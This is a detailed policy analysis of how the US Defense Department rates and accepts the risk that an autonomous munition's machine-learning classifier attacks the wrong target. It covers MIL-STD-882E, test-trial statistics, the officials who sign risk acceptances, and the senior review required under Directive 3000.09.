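The munition has no check between a wrong classification and an attack, which would make the risk high. One could object that a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 has no defect if its specification allows that rate.

The same risk can therefore be serious under the general matrix and high under the software procedure. The Department of Defense requires programmes to use both the matrix and the table that covers incomplete software tasks when an official accepts the risk, so a serious rating from the matrix should not cancel a high rating for unfinished analysis.

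### What code analysis can show about a learned model

Conventional targeting software might contain a rule to attack any object that has tracks and is longer than six metres. An engineer can read that rule, realise that it also covers a large tracked excavator, and change it. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and no line of it mentions tracks. Much the same code could recognise tanks or cats, depending on the weights, which are often millions of numbers that the training process has adjusted.

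Code analysis can still establish that the software loads the approved weights, scales the camera's images correctly, applies the confidence threshold before an attack, and never arms the warhead without a classification. A mistake in any of these could cause a wrong engagement. But an engineer who verifies all of this code still won't know whether the classifier mistakes excavators for tanks.

In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (2021), Navy engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards listed questions for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which was investigating policy for AI in weapons. One question was what it means to analyse a neural network's architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of how it works. They also proposed identifying "AI type" functions for special analysis, including any function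 that developers built from a sample of the cases it will face. The munition's classifier would qualify, since no training set contains every vehicle on a battlefield.

A programme that reviews only the code around the model's weights could mark the code analysis as complete and avoid the automatic high risk. It could also decide that the task is incomplete because nobody has analysed the part of the software that picks the targets, which makes the risk high. The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E does not deal with learned models, so a programme could defend either decision. But the stated purpose of level of rigor is to provide sufficient confidence that a function will perform as required, and a review that leaves out the weights provides little confidence about target recognition.

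### How many trials it takes

Since reading the code cannot establish the error rate, the programme has to estimate it by testing. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the classifier makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound falls slowly as the number of trials grows:

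| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound | Risk at that bound or just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | High |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Serious |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

Six hundred trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate near 1 in 200, which would make the hazard occasional and the risk high. The same test could also support a medium rating, because a programme that used the observed rate of zero would call the hazard improbable. MIL-STD-882E calls for "appropriate and representative" data, but its rules for choosing a probability level do not mention confidence bounds.

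A bad classifier can also pass by luck. One that errs once in 500 engagements, whose risk should rate as high, has about a 30% chance of completing 600 trials without an error. A fairly good classifier may make an error in a longer test. At the munition's assumed error rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error is only about 22%. A single error would not rule out a serious rating, but the testers would then need about 4,700 trials to exclude an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

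Three thousand live attacks would use three times as many munitions as the fleet will ever fire. The programme would have to run most of the trials without using up munitions, for example by carrying the sensor on an aircraft or giving the classifier recorded and simulated images. This makes thousands of trials practical but harder to keep independent, because 3,000 video frames of the same ten trucks are much closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

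### Why a new environment voids the bound

The calculation treats the trials as a random sample of the engagements the munition will face. If the munition is used in a setting the trials did not represent, the bound no longer applies, however many trials the programme ran.

Suppose the classifier errs once in 10,000 engagements in open desert but once in 50 in towns. Testers who run 3,000 trials in the desert have about a 74% chance of seeing no errors, in which case they would report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. That bound is correct for the desert, but if a fifth of real engagements take place in towns, the overall error rate is about 1 in 245 and the risk is high.

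More desert trials would not help, because they would not show how the system performs in towns. The programme could also test in towns, or restrict the claim to the desert. Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly, and assess hazards against it. For the munition, it might cover terrain, weather, the kinds of vehicles present and the condition of the sensor. After fielding, someone has to watch for departures from those conditions.

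Enemies make the risk harder to rate because they can deliberately create conditions that cause errors. If they learn that a certain paint pattern or decoy fools the classifier, they can use it everywhere. An error that was rare in testing could become common within weeks, with no change to the munition.

### Newer methods for machine learning

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) expects developers to start with existing risk management techniques, but concludes that the uncertainty of machine learning requires new approaches. The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command similarly says in DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that existing risk assessment processes can handle new technology, but that the techniques and criteria need to change.

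Analysts can look for hazards before there is an error rate to measure. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system's commands could be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every part works. Applied to the example munition, it could identify the risk of attacking an allied unit that moved into the area overnight, which a count of classification errors would miss. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue for using hazard analysis in every product that contains machine learning. Because traditional STPA is time-consuming and depends on experienced specialists, they propose using language models to automate part of a modified version, with people overseeing the critical steps. Theirs is a position paper, so it does not establish that the automated analysis finds the important hazards.

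Army engineers have tried to connect model testing to MIL-STD-882E more directly. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues describe a "safety score" that weights each kind of correct or incorrect result by its consequences. Ordinary accuracy counts a missed tank and an attacked ambulance as one error each, while the safety score can give the ambulance a much larger weight. Werner and colleagues suggest using the standard's severity and probability criteria to set the weights, which would leave less to expert opinion. They also extend level of rigor to the training data, for instance by checking for missing values, wrong labels and class imbalances.

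The same project used falsification, a search for inputs that make a model break a safety condition. In a driving simulation, the search found manoeuvres by a lead car that caused the model-controlled car behind to crash into it. Such a search can expose failures that thousands of ordinary trials would miss. But it does not show how often those failures will occur in use, so it helps engineers fix a classifier more than it helps them choose a probability level.

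Jin (2025) proposes a framework for the Department of Defense's AI systems. It includes claims-based assurance, in which developers state what they believe about a system and support each claim with evidence. For the munition, one claim could be that its error rate in open desert is below 1 in 1,000. The person who accepts the risk would then at least see that the figure applies only to open desert.

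Civil aviation is taking a more restrictive approach. A draft standard for machine learning, ARP6983, covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, according to SAE International (2025). It also excludes functions above assurance level C, which is two steps below the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. MIL-STD-882E has no comparable limit, so a military programme can give a learned classifier control over a catastrophic hazard as long as the right official accepts the risk.

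### Efforts to revise the standard

The Air Force Materiel Command drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to MIL-STD-882E, in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and noted that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index were unfinished.

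Green also describes fourteen level-of-rigor tasks that Bruce Nagy developed for AI. Nagy was one of the Navy engineers who had questioned the code analysis requirement. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and each comes with questions for judging whether the function is safe and reliable. The number of tasks a developer must carry out depends on how much confidence is needed in the function. This would keep the basic idea of the software procedure but give engineers more useful work than reading the code around a neural network.

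In February 2021 the Pentagon decided to set up the working group that is now considering a revision of MIL-STD-882E. Hales recounts that the group first looked for a non-government standard to replace it. It identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022. Among other problems, the rejected standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

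The group began assessing gaps in MIL-STD-882E in May 2023 and expected the assessment to take two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported that the group had scheduled six meetings between August and October of that year to review the 62 gaps and their priorities. They did not say how many of the gaps concern AI. Any revision would come in stages, 882F first and 882G later.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe a Defense Acquisition University course that covers a criticality index for AI safety functions and teaches engineers to identify evidence of completed AI level-of-rigor tasks. MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, includes neither the index nor the tasks. Until the standard is revised, to rate the munition's classifier, an engineer who takes the course still has to use the 2012 tables or get a tailored version approved.

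## Who signs for each level of risk

The general matrix makes the example munition's classifier a serious risk, while the software procedure could make it a high one. A different official accepts each level. The Department of Defense assigns the levels in Instruction 5000.88:

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the user representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive (CAE) or defense acquisition executive | Yes |
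| Serious | An official at the program executive officer (PEO) level | Yes |
| Medium or low | Program manager | No, but the representative still takes part in the process |

These officials must accept the risks before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. If nobody at the PEO level will accept a serious risk, the programme must lower it before the programme runs the test or fields the weapon. Fielding decisions and acquisition programme reviews must address the status of every serious and high risk. For medium and low risks, the program manager only has to report the status at technical reviews.

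The defense acquisition executive is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The instruction does not explain when the under secretary, rather than the CAE, accepts a high risk. This probably happens in the largest programmes, where the under secretary already decides whether a programme may move to its next stage. The under secretary could therefore accept a high risk in a weapon and later take part in its senior review.

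Which official accepts the risk can also depend on which organisation buys the weapon. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023) offers the centre's programmes numerical thresholds per flight hour, sortie or use that are much stricter than the example bounds in MIL-STD-882E. Under these thresholds, one wrong attack in 2,000 uses would count as probable instead of remote, so the risk would be high and the CAE would have to accept it. To bring the risk down to serious, the classifier would need to make fewer than one error in 100,000 engagements. The thresholds are optional, so two offices could send the same munition to different officials without either breaking a rule.

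### Where the rule comes from

The list of officials has hardly changed since 2012, although it has moved twice. Gill (2012), in *ESOH Risk Acceptance Requirements and Scenarios*, a presentation by a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, quoted it from the twelfth enclosure of Instruction 5000.02. By January 2015 it was in the third enclosure, on systems engineering, as Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, told the same industry conference on behalf of Air Force headquarters. ("ESOH" stands for environment, safety and occupational health.)

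In January 2020 the Pentagon reissued Instruction 5000.02 as a shorter document on the routes for buying weapons, and kept the old text in force as 5000.02T while it wrote replacements. Instruction 5000.88 replaced the systems engineering enclosure that November. The transition ended in June 2022 with a change to the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), which includes a table showing where each part of the old instruction went.

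The program manager used to document the risk acceptances, but now the lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, documents them. The 2020 text also added the defense acquisition executive as an alternative to the CAE.

The Department of Defense did not promptly update MIL-STD-882E to reflect these moves. The standard's 2012 scope paragraph cited Instruction 5000.02 for the definition of the risk acceptance authorities, but from November 2020 the current 5000.02 did not contain the list. Change 1 corrected the scope paragraph in September 2023, but a passage of the standard posted on AcqNotes still refers readers to 5000.02 when a risk turns out to be higher or lower than expected.

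That outdated reference could mislead someone, because 5000.02 does have a sentence about accepting risks. Under its 2022 text, the program manager determines, in consultation with the user representative, which safety risks the program must eliminate or reduce and which "can be accepted". This probably means that the program manager sorts the risks and then sends the serious and high ones to the officials in 5000.88, but on its own the sentence seems to let the program manager decide about every risk, including high ones. Sorting the risks still gives the program manager a lot of influence, since a PEO will normally see only those that the program office has logged and rated as serious.

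Instruction 5000.88 appears to still be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, has entries as late as 28 August 2026 and includes it with its original date and no changes. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and shows no replacement. The Pentagon revised 5000.02 on 8 April 2026, but the Department of War still listed 5000.88 separately after that.

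### The user representative's concurrence

The acquisition officials who accept a risk are rarely the people it endangers. According to Forbes, the Pentagon gave the user representative a formal role so that the people who operate and maintain a system could stop officials from accepting a risk they find unacceptable. The Department of the Navy (2007) had a similar concern in its system safety instruction, where it called safety an inherent responsibility of command and wanted programmes to consider the user community in their designs.

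According to Forbes, if the official accepting the risk is a general officer or a senior civilian executive, the representative must be one too. So if the CAE is deciding whether to accept a high risk in the example munition, a captain from the unit that tried it out cannot concur for the Army.

For fielding, the representative is the command or agency formally designated to represent users in the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's process for deciding what its forces need. But the Pentagon replaced that process in January 2026, according to DAU, so the definition now refers to a defunct process. Whichever command represents users under the new process will probably become the representative, and a programme would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

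It is less clear whether the user representative's concurrence is binding. Gill called it a recommendation and said the acceptance authority can still decline to accept the risk. Forbes wrote that the CAE cannot accept a high risk unless the user representative agrees. These statements are compatible if the CAE needs the representative's agreement to accept the risk but can still refuse after getting it. This reading also fits Instruction 5000.88 best, because the instruction requires formal concurrence before the decision and has no procedure for overriding a refusal.

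But a refusal may not keep a weapon out of use once units have it. Under a 2015 Air Force policy that Forbes described, if the CAE and the user representative could not agree to accept a high risk in an aircraft already in service, the commander of each command that flew it decided whether to ground that command's aircraft or accept the risk and keep flying. Neither the program manager, the CAE nor the user representative could ground the fleet. No commander has that choice for a munition that no unit has received yet, so a refusal works much more like a veto.

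The policy also separated system risks from operational risks, which commanders can accept without consulting the acquisition officials. A fuze that arms early is a system risk. Flying the munition near a road full of refugees looks like an operational risk, but the system also contributes if its classifier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

### Civilians and allies have no representative

The fuze might kill the soldiers who carry the munition, so a user representative has to agree on their behalf before anyone accepts that risk.

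The user representative's concurrence is a poor safeguard against classifier errors, because the people most likely to die in a wrong engagement are in or near the misidentified vehicle. If that vehicle is an American ambulance, the user representative may speak for its crew, at least if they belong to a service that uses the munition. Nobody in the acceptance process represents an allied tank crew or a civilian truck driver. The command that concurs also gets the munition's military benefit, while much of the danger falls on people outside that command.

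The definition for tests is a little broader because it depends on who is responsible for the people at risk rather than who will use the weapon. It still assumes that some command or agency is responsible for them. That is reasonable for range staff but much less so for a family driving past the fence.

Other parts of the system give civilians some protection. The programme has to consider the public when it identifies hazards, and the official who accepts the risk can refuse because of the danger to civilians. Lawyers also review new weapons. The Department of the Air Force (2025) requires a legal review of every munition that meets its definition of a weapon, and specifies that a safety analysis does not count as a legal review. But a lawyer who finds a munition lawful has not accepted a rate of one wrong attack in 2,000 on behalf of the people it might hit by mistake.

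It is hard to see who could give that agreement for civilians in a war that has not started. A programme could still ask the Pentagon's civilian harm specialists for a written opinion and attach it to the papers that the PEO or CAE signs. The acceptance rule neither requires nor prevents this.

### What one acceptance covers

An acceptance is valid for one configuration of the system, used within given operating limits and in a given environment, as Gill explained. For a learned classifier, the configuration should include the exact version of the model's weights, since a different set of weights can produce different errors on the same hardware. (An update to the model can therefore require a new acceptance.)

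The environment can change who has to sign. Suppose a munition's classifier errs once in 10,000 engagements in open desert but once in 50 in towns. The risk is serious in the desert, so an official at the PEO level can accept it, but high in towns, so using the same munition there requires the CAE's acceptance. An acceptance that doesn't state the environment would hide this difference.

Officials may also have to accept the risk from the same hazard several times before fielding. Gill advised programmes to review the plan before each test, or before each series of tests with the same configuration and environment, and look for hazards and safeguards that exist only in the test. The right official then accepts each risk as part of the program manager's safety release for the test.

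These safeguards can make an unreliable prototype less risky than the finished weapon. Suppose an early version of the munition picks the wrong object once in 50 launches, but the range is so well cleared that a wrong attack has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing anyone. The probability of a death is then 1 in 5 million per launch, which is improbable, so the risk is medium and the program manager can accept it. When the weapon is fielded, its classifier makes one error in 2,000 engagements, 40 times fewer than before, but there are people around the targets. The risk is then serious, and someone at the PEO level has to accept it.

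Policy requires risk acceptance before each exposure, so at fielding the official should accept the current risk, even if the programme intends to reduce it later. If engineers plan to add a friend-or-foe signal next year, they cannot count its benefit when the first unit receives the munition this year. Gill linked this timing to the disappearance of the term "residual risk" from MIL-STD-882E.

### Joint programmes and unclear cases

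When several services buy a weapon together, officials from the lead component, the military department or agency in charge of the programme, accept its risks. If the Army led development of the example munition and the Marine Corps also bought it, the Army's acquisition executive would accept a high risk for both services. The Department of the Navy's acquisition executive would not sign, although marines would carry and launch the weapon.

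The Marine Corps would have a say through its user representative. Gill wrote that a representative from each participating service must concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, and that users from each service should also be involved in accepting lower risks. That advice was based partly on a draft guidebook. Instruction 5000.88 refers only to "the user representative", so a joint programme should decide early whose concurrence it needs.

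When a programme in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center does not know which official should accept a risk, it asks the centre's system safety manager, who consults the relevant major command, Air Force headquarters and the service's acquisition policy staff before answering. This procedure is for risks that the programme has already identified. It would help if one table rated a classifier risk serious and another rated it high, but not if the programme had left wrong engagements out of the hazard log.

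Responsibility can also be unclear when one programme's product is part of another's. An engine failure might be a serious risk for the office that buys the engine but only a medium risk for an aircraft with several engines. The centre's system safety office settles disagreements between directorates about which rating to report. A similar disagreement could arise if several weapons shared one classifier. The classifier's programme might rate a wrong identification as serious, while the programme for a weapon with an independent check before each attack might rate it as medium.

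If a programme on the Pentagon's software route, or on its route for rapid prototyping and fielding, produces a serious or high risk, its manager must also give the risk assessment to the manager of the overall system before the designated official signs. This should help prevent the official from accepting a classifier's risk without considering the warhead it controls.

The centre's program managers can also send a risk to a more senior official than its rating requires. They can treat a medium risk as serious, or a serious one as high if the PEO concurs, for example when the issue is highly visible. For the example munition, this is probably the simplest way to handle the conflicting ratings. The CAE would see the risk whichever table was right, and the programme wouldn't have to argue over whether a classifier that meets its specification can have a defect.

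Service weapon safety boards advise on these decisions. The Air Force's munitions board reviews the risk assessment and recommends whether the service's chief of safety should certify the munition. Under Department of the Air Force rules, any risk that the programme cannot adequately reduce must still be accepted by the official for that risk level.

### The new acquisition offices

The rule in Instruction 5000.88 dates from 2020, before the Pentagon began replacing PEOs with portfolio acquisition executives, and the instruction does not mention the new title. But it assigns serious risks to the "program executive officer-level" rather than to a named post, so an executive who takes over a PEO's portfolio would probably also take over the authority to accept those risks.

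The Air Force made this transfer fairly simple by renaming all its PEOs as portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). References to PEOs in the Air Force's Modernization Process Model now mean the new executives, and other policies will change later. The same memorandum gave the executives authority to decide whether most of their programmes move to the next stage. AFACPO does not mention accepting safety risks, which is a separate power. An executive can approve the munition for production, but if its classifier is a high risk, the CAE still has to accept that risk.

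Instruction 5000.88 still reserves acceptance of high risks for the CAE or the defense acquisition executive. Secretary Hegseth's speech announcing the reform did not change that, although it could be read as putting every safety decision in the portfolio under one person. Lopez reported that Hegseth said the chain of authority would run directly from the program manager to the portfolio executive, whom he called the "single accountable official".

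The reform may also change how portfolio executives weigh a risk. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives them authority to move money and quickly adjust a system's features so that they can deliver on time and under budget. When a program manager brings them a serious risk, they could use that authority to fund more work on the classifier. But they are also under pressure to deliver the munition quickly, and accepting the risk is usually faster than fixing it. PEOs also had to balance risk against cost and schedule, but the reform puts more emphasis on speed.

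In the Army, it is harder to tell who is at the PEO level. The portfolio executive for fires, which covers weapons such as artillery and missiles, oversees three capability program executives, and either level could be considered the successor to the old PEOs. If the capability program executives accepted serious risks, the portfolio executive might never sign for any of them. The Army could resolve this by stating in its own safety rules which post accepts serious risks.

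It is similarly unclear which risks the Army's planned portfolio executive for autonomy would accept, because Instruction 5000.88 predates the post and does not cover it. If the new executive has the same rank and role as the other portfolio executives, then presumably that executive would accept the example munition's serious risks and the Army's acquisition executive would accept its high risks.

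It is less clear where the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems fits, because the post is outside the chain that runs from a program manager up to a military department's CAE. Instruction 5000.88 has no level for such a manager and does not state the post's authority to accept risks. In a comparable Air Force case, a different direct reporting manager, for critical major weapon systems, makes the program decisions for some of the service's weapons. Such a manager can therefore take program decisions away from a portfolio executive, but AFACPO does not indicate that the authority to accept hazards moves too.

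This gap may matter little if Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to advance autonomous warfare, leaves most programmes with the military departments. Army officials would still accept every level of risk for a munition that an Army programme office develops. The gap would matter more if the unmanned systems manager ran the programme directly, because there might then be no CAE above the program manager. The defense acquisition executive could accept a high risk under the existing wording, but it would be unclear which official at the PEO level could accept a serious one. The programme would need a written decision on who that is before the first live test.

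## Obtaining senior approval for an autonomous weapon

Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon must also pass the senior review under the version of Directive 3000.09 in force at the time.

### Which version is in force

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, required an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

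The Pentagon could have issued a revised directive without publishing it. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Congress should still know of any change to the directive, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

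### Which weapons need the review

The 2023 text includes a flow chart with four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon does not need a new senior review.

| Question | Answer for the example munition |
|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will units use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No. It is new and selects its own targets |
| Does it attack equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks? | No. It looks for targets to attack, and nobody supervises it |
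| Does it attack equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? | No, for the same reasons |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming electronics? | No. It carries an explosive warhead |

The munition therefore needs the review. The directive's four exempt uses are semi-autonomous use and the uses in the last three rows.

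Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on both what it can do and how the military intends to use it. The category includes some munitions that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only targets the operator has selected will be in view when the seeker switches on. The example munition could therefore count as semi-autonomous, without any change to its airframe or classifier, if an operator picked a particular column of enemy tanks and timed the launch so that the munition started looking only when it was above that column.

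A design rule can have a similar effect. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out an entire attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. A small change to the software or the operating procedures could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon.

In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) points out that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012.

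The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target "materiel", the military's term for equipment. Scharre gives aircraft and vehicles as examples, so an exempt weapon could presumably still kill a pilot or a driver. The original directive required people to be in the same place as an exempt weapon, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition. It also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and Scharre notes that this exemption isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

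If the Army added an abort button to the example munition and had it circle over a convoy of driverless trucks, attacking any armour that came near, the programme could argue that it was a supervised weapon defending uncrewed vehicles and therefore exempt from senior review. Yet its classifier would be as likely as before to mistake a civilian truck for a tank. The argument would fail if the operator usually had too little time to stop a bad attack, because the weapon would then not count as supervised.

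The directive does not identify who decides that a weapon is exempt. It makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for ensuring that the Pentagon's acquisition guidance requires programmes to document the decision. Programmes should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route they use. Scharre compares the requirement to a box programmes have to check. Before 2023, a weapon could go through the whole acquisition process without anyone having to consider whether it needed the review.

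The military department that develops a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so the department probably also decides when a weapon doesn't need review. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

### Who approves the weapon

| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Approves | Approves |
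| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approves | Approves |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approves | No approval role |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No approval role | Approves |

Under the original directive, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics took part in both approvals. Scharre explains that the Pentagon split that office in two in 2018, and the 2023 version divided the approvals between its successors. The technical official who approves the munition's design is therefore not one of the three who approve the finished weapon.

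All three officials at each stage must approve. The directive has no procedure for overruling one who refuses. If the review does not end in approval, the flow chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

In a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin detailed engineering of the weapon. In other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. The Army would therefore need the second approval before sending twenty prototype munitions to a unit in combat, but not before firing them on a test range.

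The secretary of the military department submits the weapon, and the request goes to the under secretary for policy. A working group then helps the three officials consider it. The under secretary for policy assigns the chair, and the other members represent:

- the under secretaries for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment;
- the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief digital and AI officer, and its director of operational test and evaluation;
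- the Joint Staff's offices for strategy, for communications and cyber, and for force structure, and the chairman's legal counsel.

Members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so the company that built the classifier cannot be a member. The membership list also omits the user representative and the acquisition executive who might have accepted the classifier's risk.

The working group and the flow chart were the main practical improvements made in 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions had turned an ill-defined process into a clear procedure.

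### What the officials must verify

The Department of Defense gives the reviewers a separate list of criteria for each stage. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | The weapon, its procedures and its training have shown that they can do so, and can use the weapon lawfully |
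| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time, area and other limits, or else to stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place to minimise them, and the programme monitors for changes that could cause them |
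| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI principles | There are plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with them |
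| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The Congressional Research Service explains the requirement for human judgment as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each attack. The example munition could meet the requirement if commanders understood its classifier's weaknesses well enough to decide where to send it.

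The limits on an attack could also affect the munition's design. The operator cannot intervene after launch, so the munition has to stop by itself when it runs out of time or leaves its area. A timer that disarms the warhead after 20 minutes might be enough to enforce the time limit.

The AI principles could be harder to satisfy. One of them, "governable", requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Once one of the example munitions is diving at a bus, nobody can call it back. The programme might argue that withdrawing the rest of the fleet counts as deactivating the system, but that would not stop the attack on the bus.

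The criterion about risks to people and objects that are not targets appears only at the first stage. Engineers may not have finished training the classifier by then, so nobody can measure how often it picks the wrong target. There should be test results by the second stage, but reviewers no longer have to verify separately that the programme has accounted for these risks. They can still raise them, because they must consider the potential consequences of an unintended engagement when they assess the testing.

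Neither list mentions MIL-STD-882E or signed risk acceptances. Both include system safety, but the documents they cite for it and related subjects are mainly about cybersecurity, protecting technology and setting military requirements. The directive makes the standard mandatory in its general policy rather than in these lists, so a reviewer could check every criterion without asking to see the hazard log.

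### How much risk the wording allows

At both stages, the officials must verify that the programme has taken steps to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The programme has to reduce unintended engagements only to "acceptable levels" in a weapon that can still do its job, because the risk would be lowest if the weapon never attacked anything.

This definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. For example, engineers could make the example munition more cautious by raising the level of confidence that its classifier needs before it attacks. Suppose the two possible settings perform like this:

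| Setting | Wrong attacks | Real tanks ignored | Chance of at least one wrong attack in 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 2,000 engagements | 1 in 10 | About 39% |
| Cautious | 1 in 10,000 engagements | 4 in 10 | About 10% |

With the cautious setting, a unit would need about 50% more munitions to attack the same number of tanks. Two officials could therefore apply the definition correctly and reach different conclusions. One who cares most about bystanders could find the normal setting unacceptable, and one who expects a large tank battle could find the cautious setting useless.

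The wording about bystanders is even looser. The design and planned use together must "account for" risks to non-targets, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. That does not necessarily mean making the risks small. A programme could argue that it had accounted for the risk to civilian trucks by estimating it and telling commanders about it.

The 2023 revision also changed how certain the Pentagon has to be that weapons will work as expected. Scharre notes that testing and training previously had to "ensure" this but now have to provide "sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, because no practical amount of testing could ensure that a weapon never attacks the wrong target. But the directive does not specify an acceptable error rate or how much confidence is needed that a weapon meets it.

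The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected these thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be to win approval. The directive contains no thresholds, sets no deadline for them and doesn't require anyone to publish them. It lists them among the Pentagon's research and development priorities, alongside new test methods, so its drafters may have thought that more research was needed before anyone could set them.

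A threshold would be of little use without a confidence level and a description of the test conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the munition makes fewer than one wrong attack in 10,000 engagements, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. NSPM-11 may lead to better test methods, because it gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

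The director of operational test and evaluation also evaluates whether testing of weapons under that office's oversight gives sufficient confidence that the programme has minimised failures. The reviewers could rely heavily on that evaluation, but the director judges only whether the risk is low enough and does not accept the risk that remains.

The directive does not assign anyone to accept the remaining risk. One could argue that the three officials accept it by implication. To verify that a programme has minimised failures, they have to find the level of unintended engagements acceptable, and if they then approve the weapon, they knowingly allow that risk.

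This reading is reasonable, but it gives the three officials a much vaguer responsibility than an official has under MIL-STD-882E. The directive doesn't require them to record the level they found acceptable. If the munition was later found to attack the wrong target once in 500 engagements, their approval might not show whether they would have accepted that rate. A risk acceptance for the same hazard would at least include a rating to compare with the new figure.

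### Waivers for urgent military need

When there is an "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the approvals can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the approvals. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch considers the waiver a significant loophole that the 2023 revision left in place.

A waiver covers only the senior approvals and the criteria for them. The requirements for realistic testing, legal review and system safety are in other parts of the directive and still apply, so an official would still have to accept the risk of each hazard that the programme had logged. If the programme had not logged wrong engagements as mishaps, the example munition could reach a unit without any senior official having signed anything about that risk.

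The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The rule also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the pending update cannot remove the requirement. But the committees might not learn of a waiver until the weapon is already in use.

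The rule comes from Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. According to an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the section also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law. That law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

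### The dispute over the update

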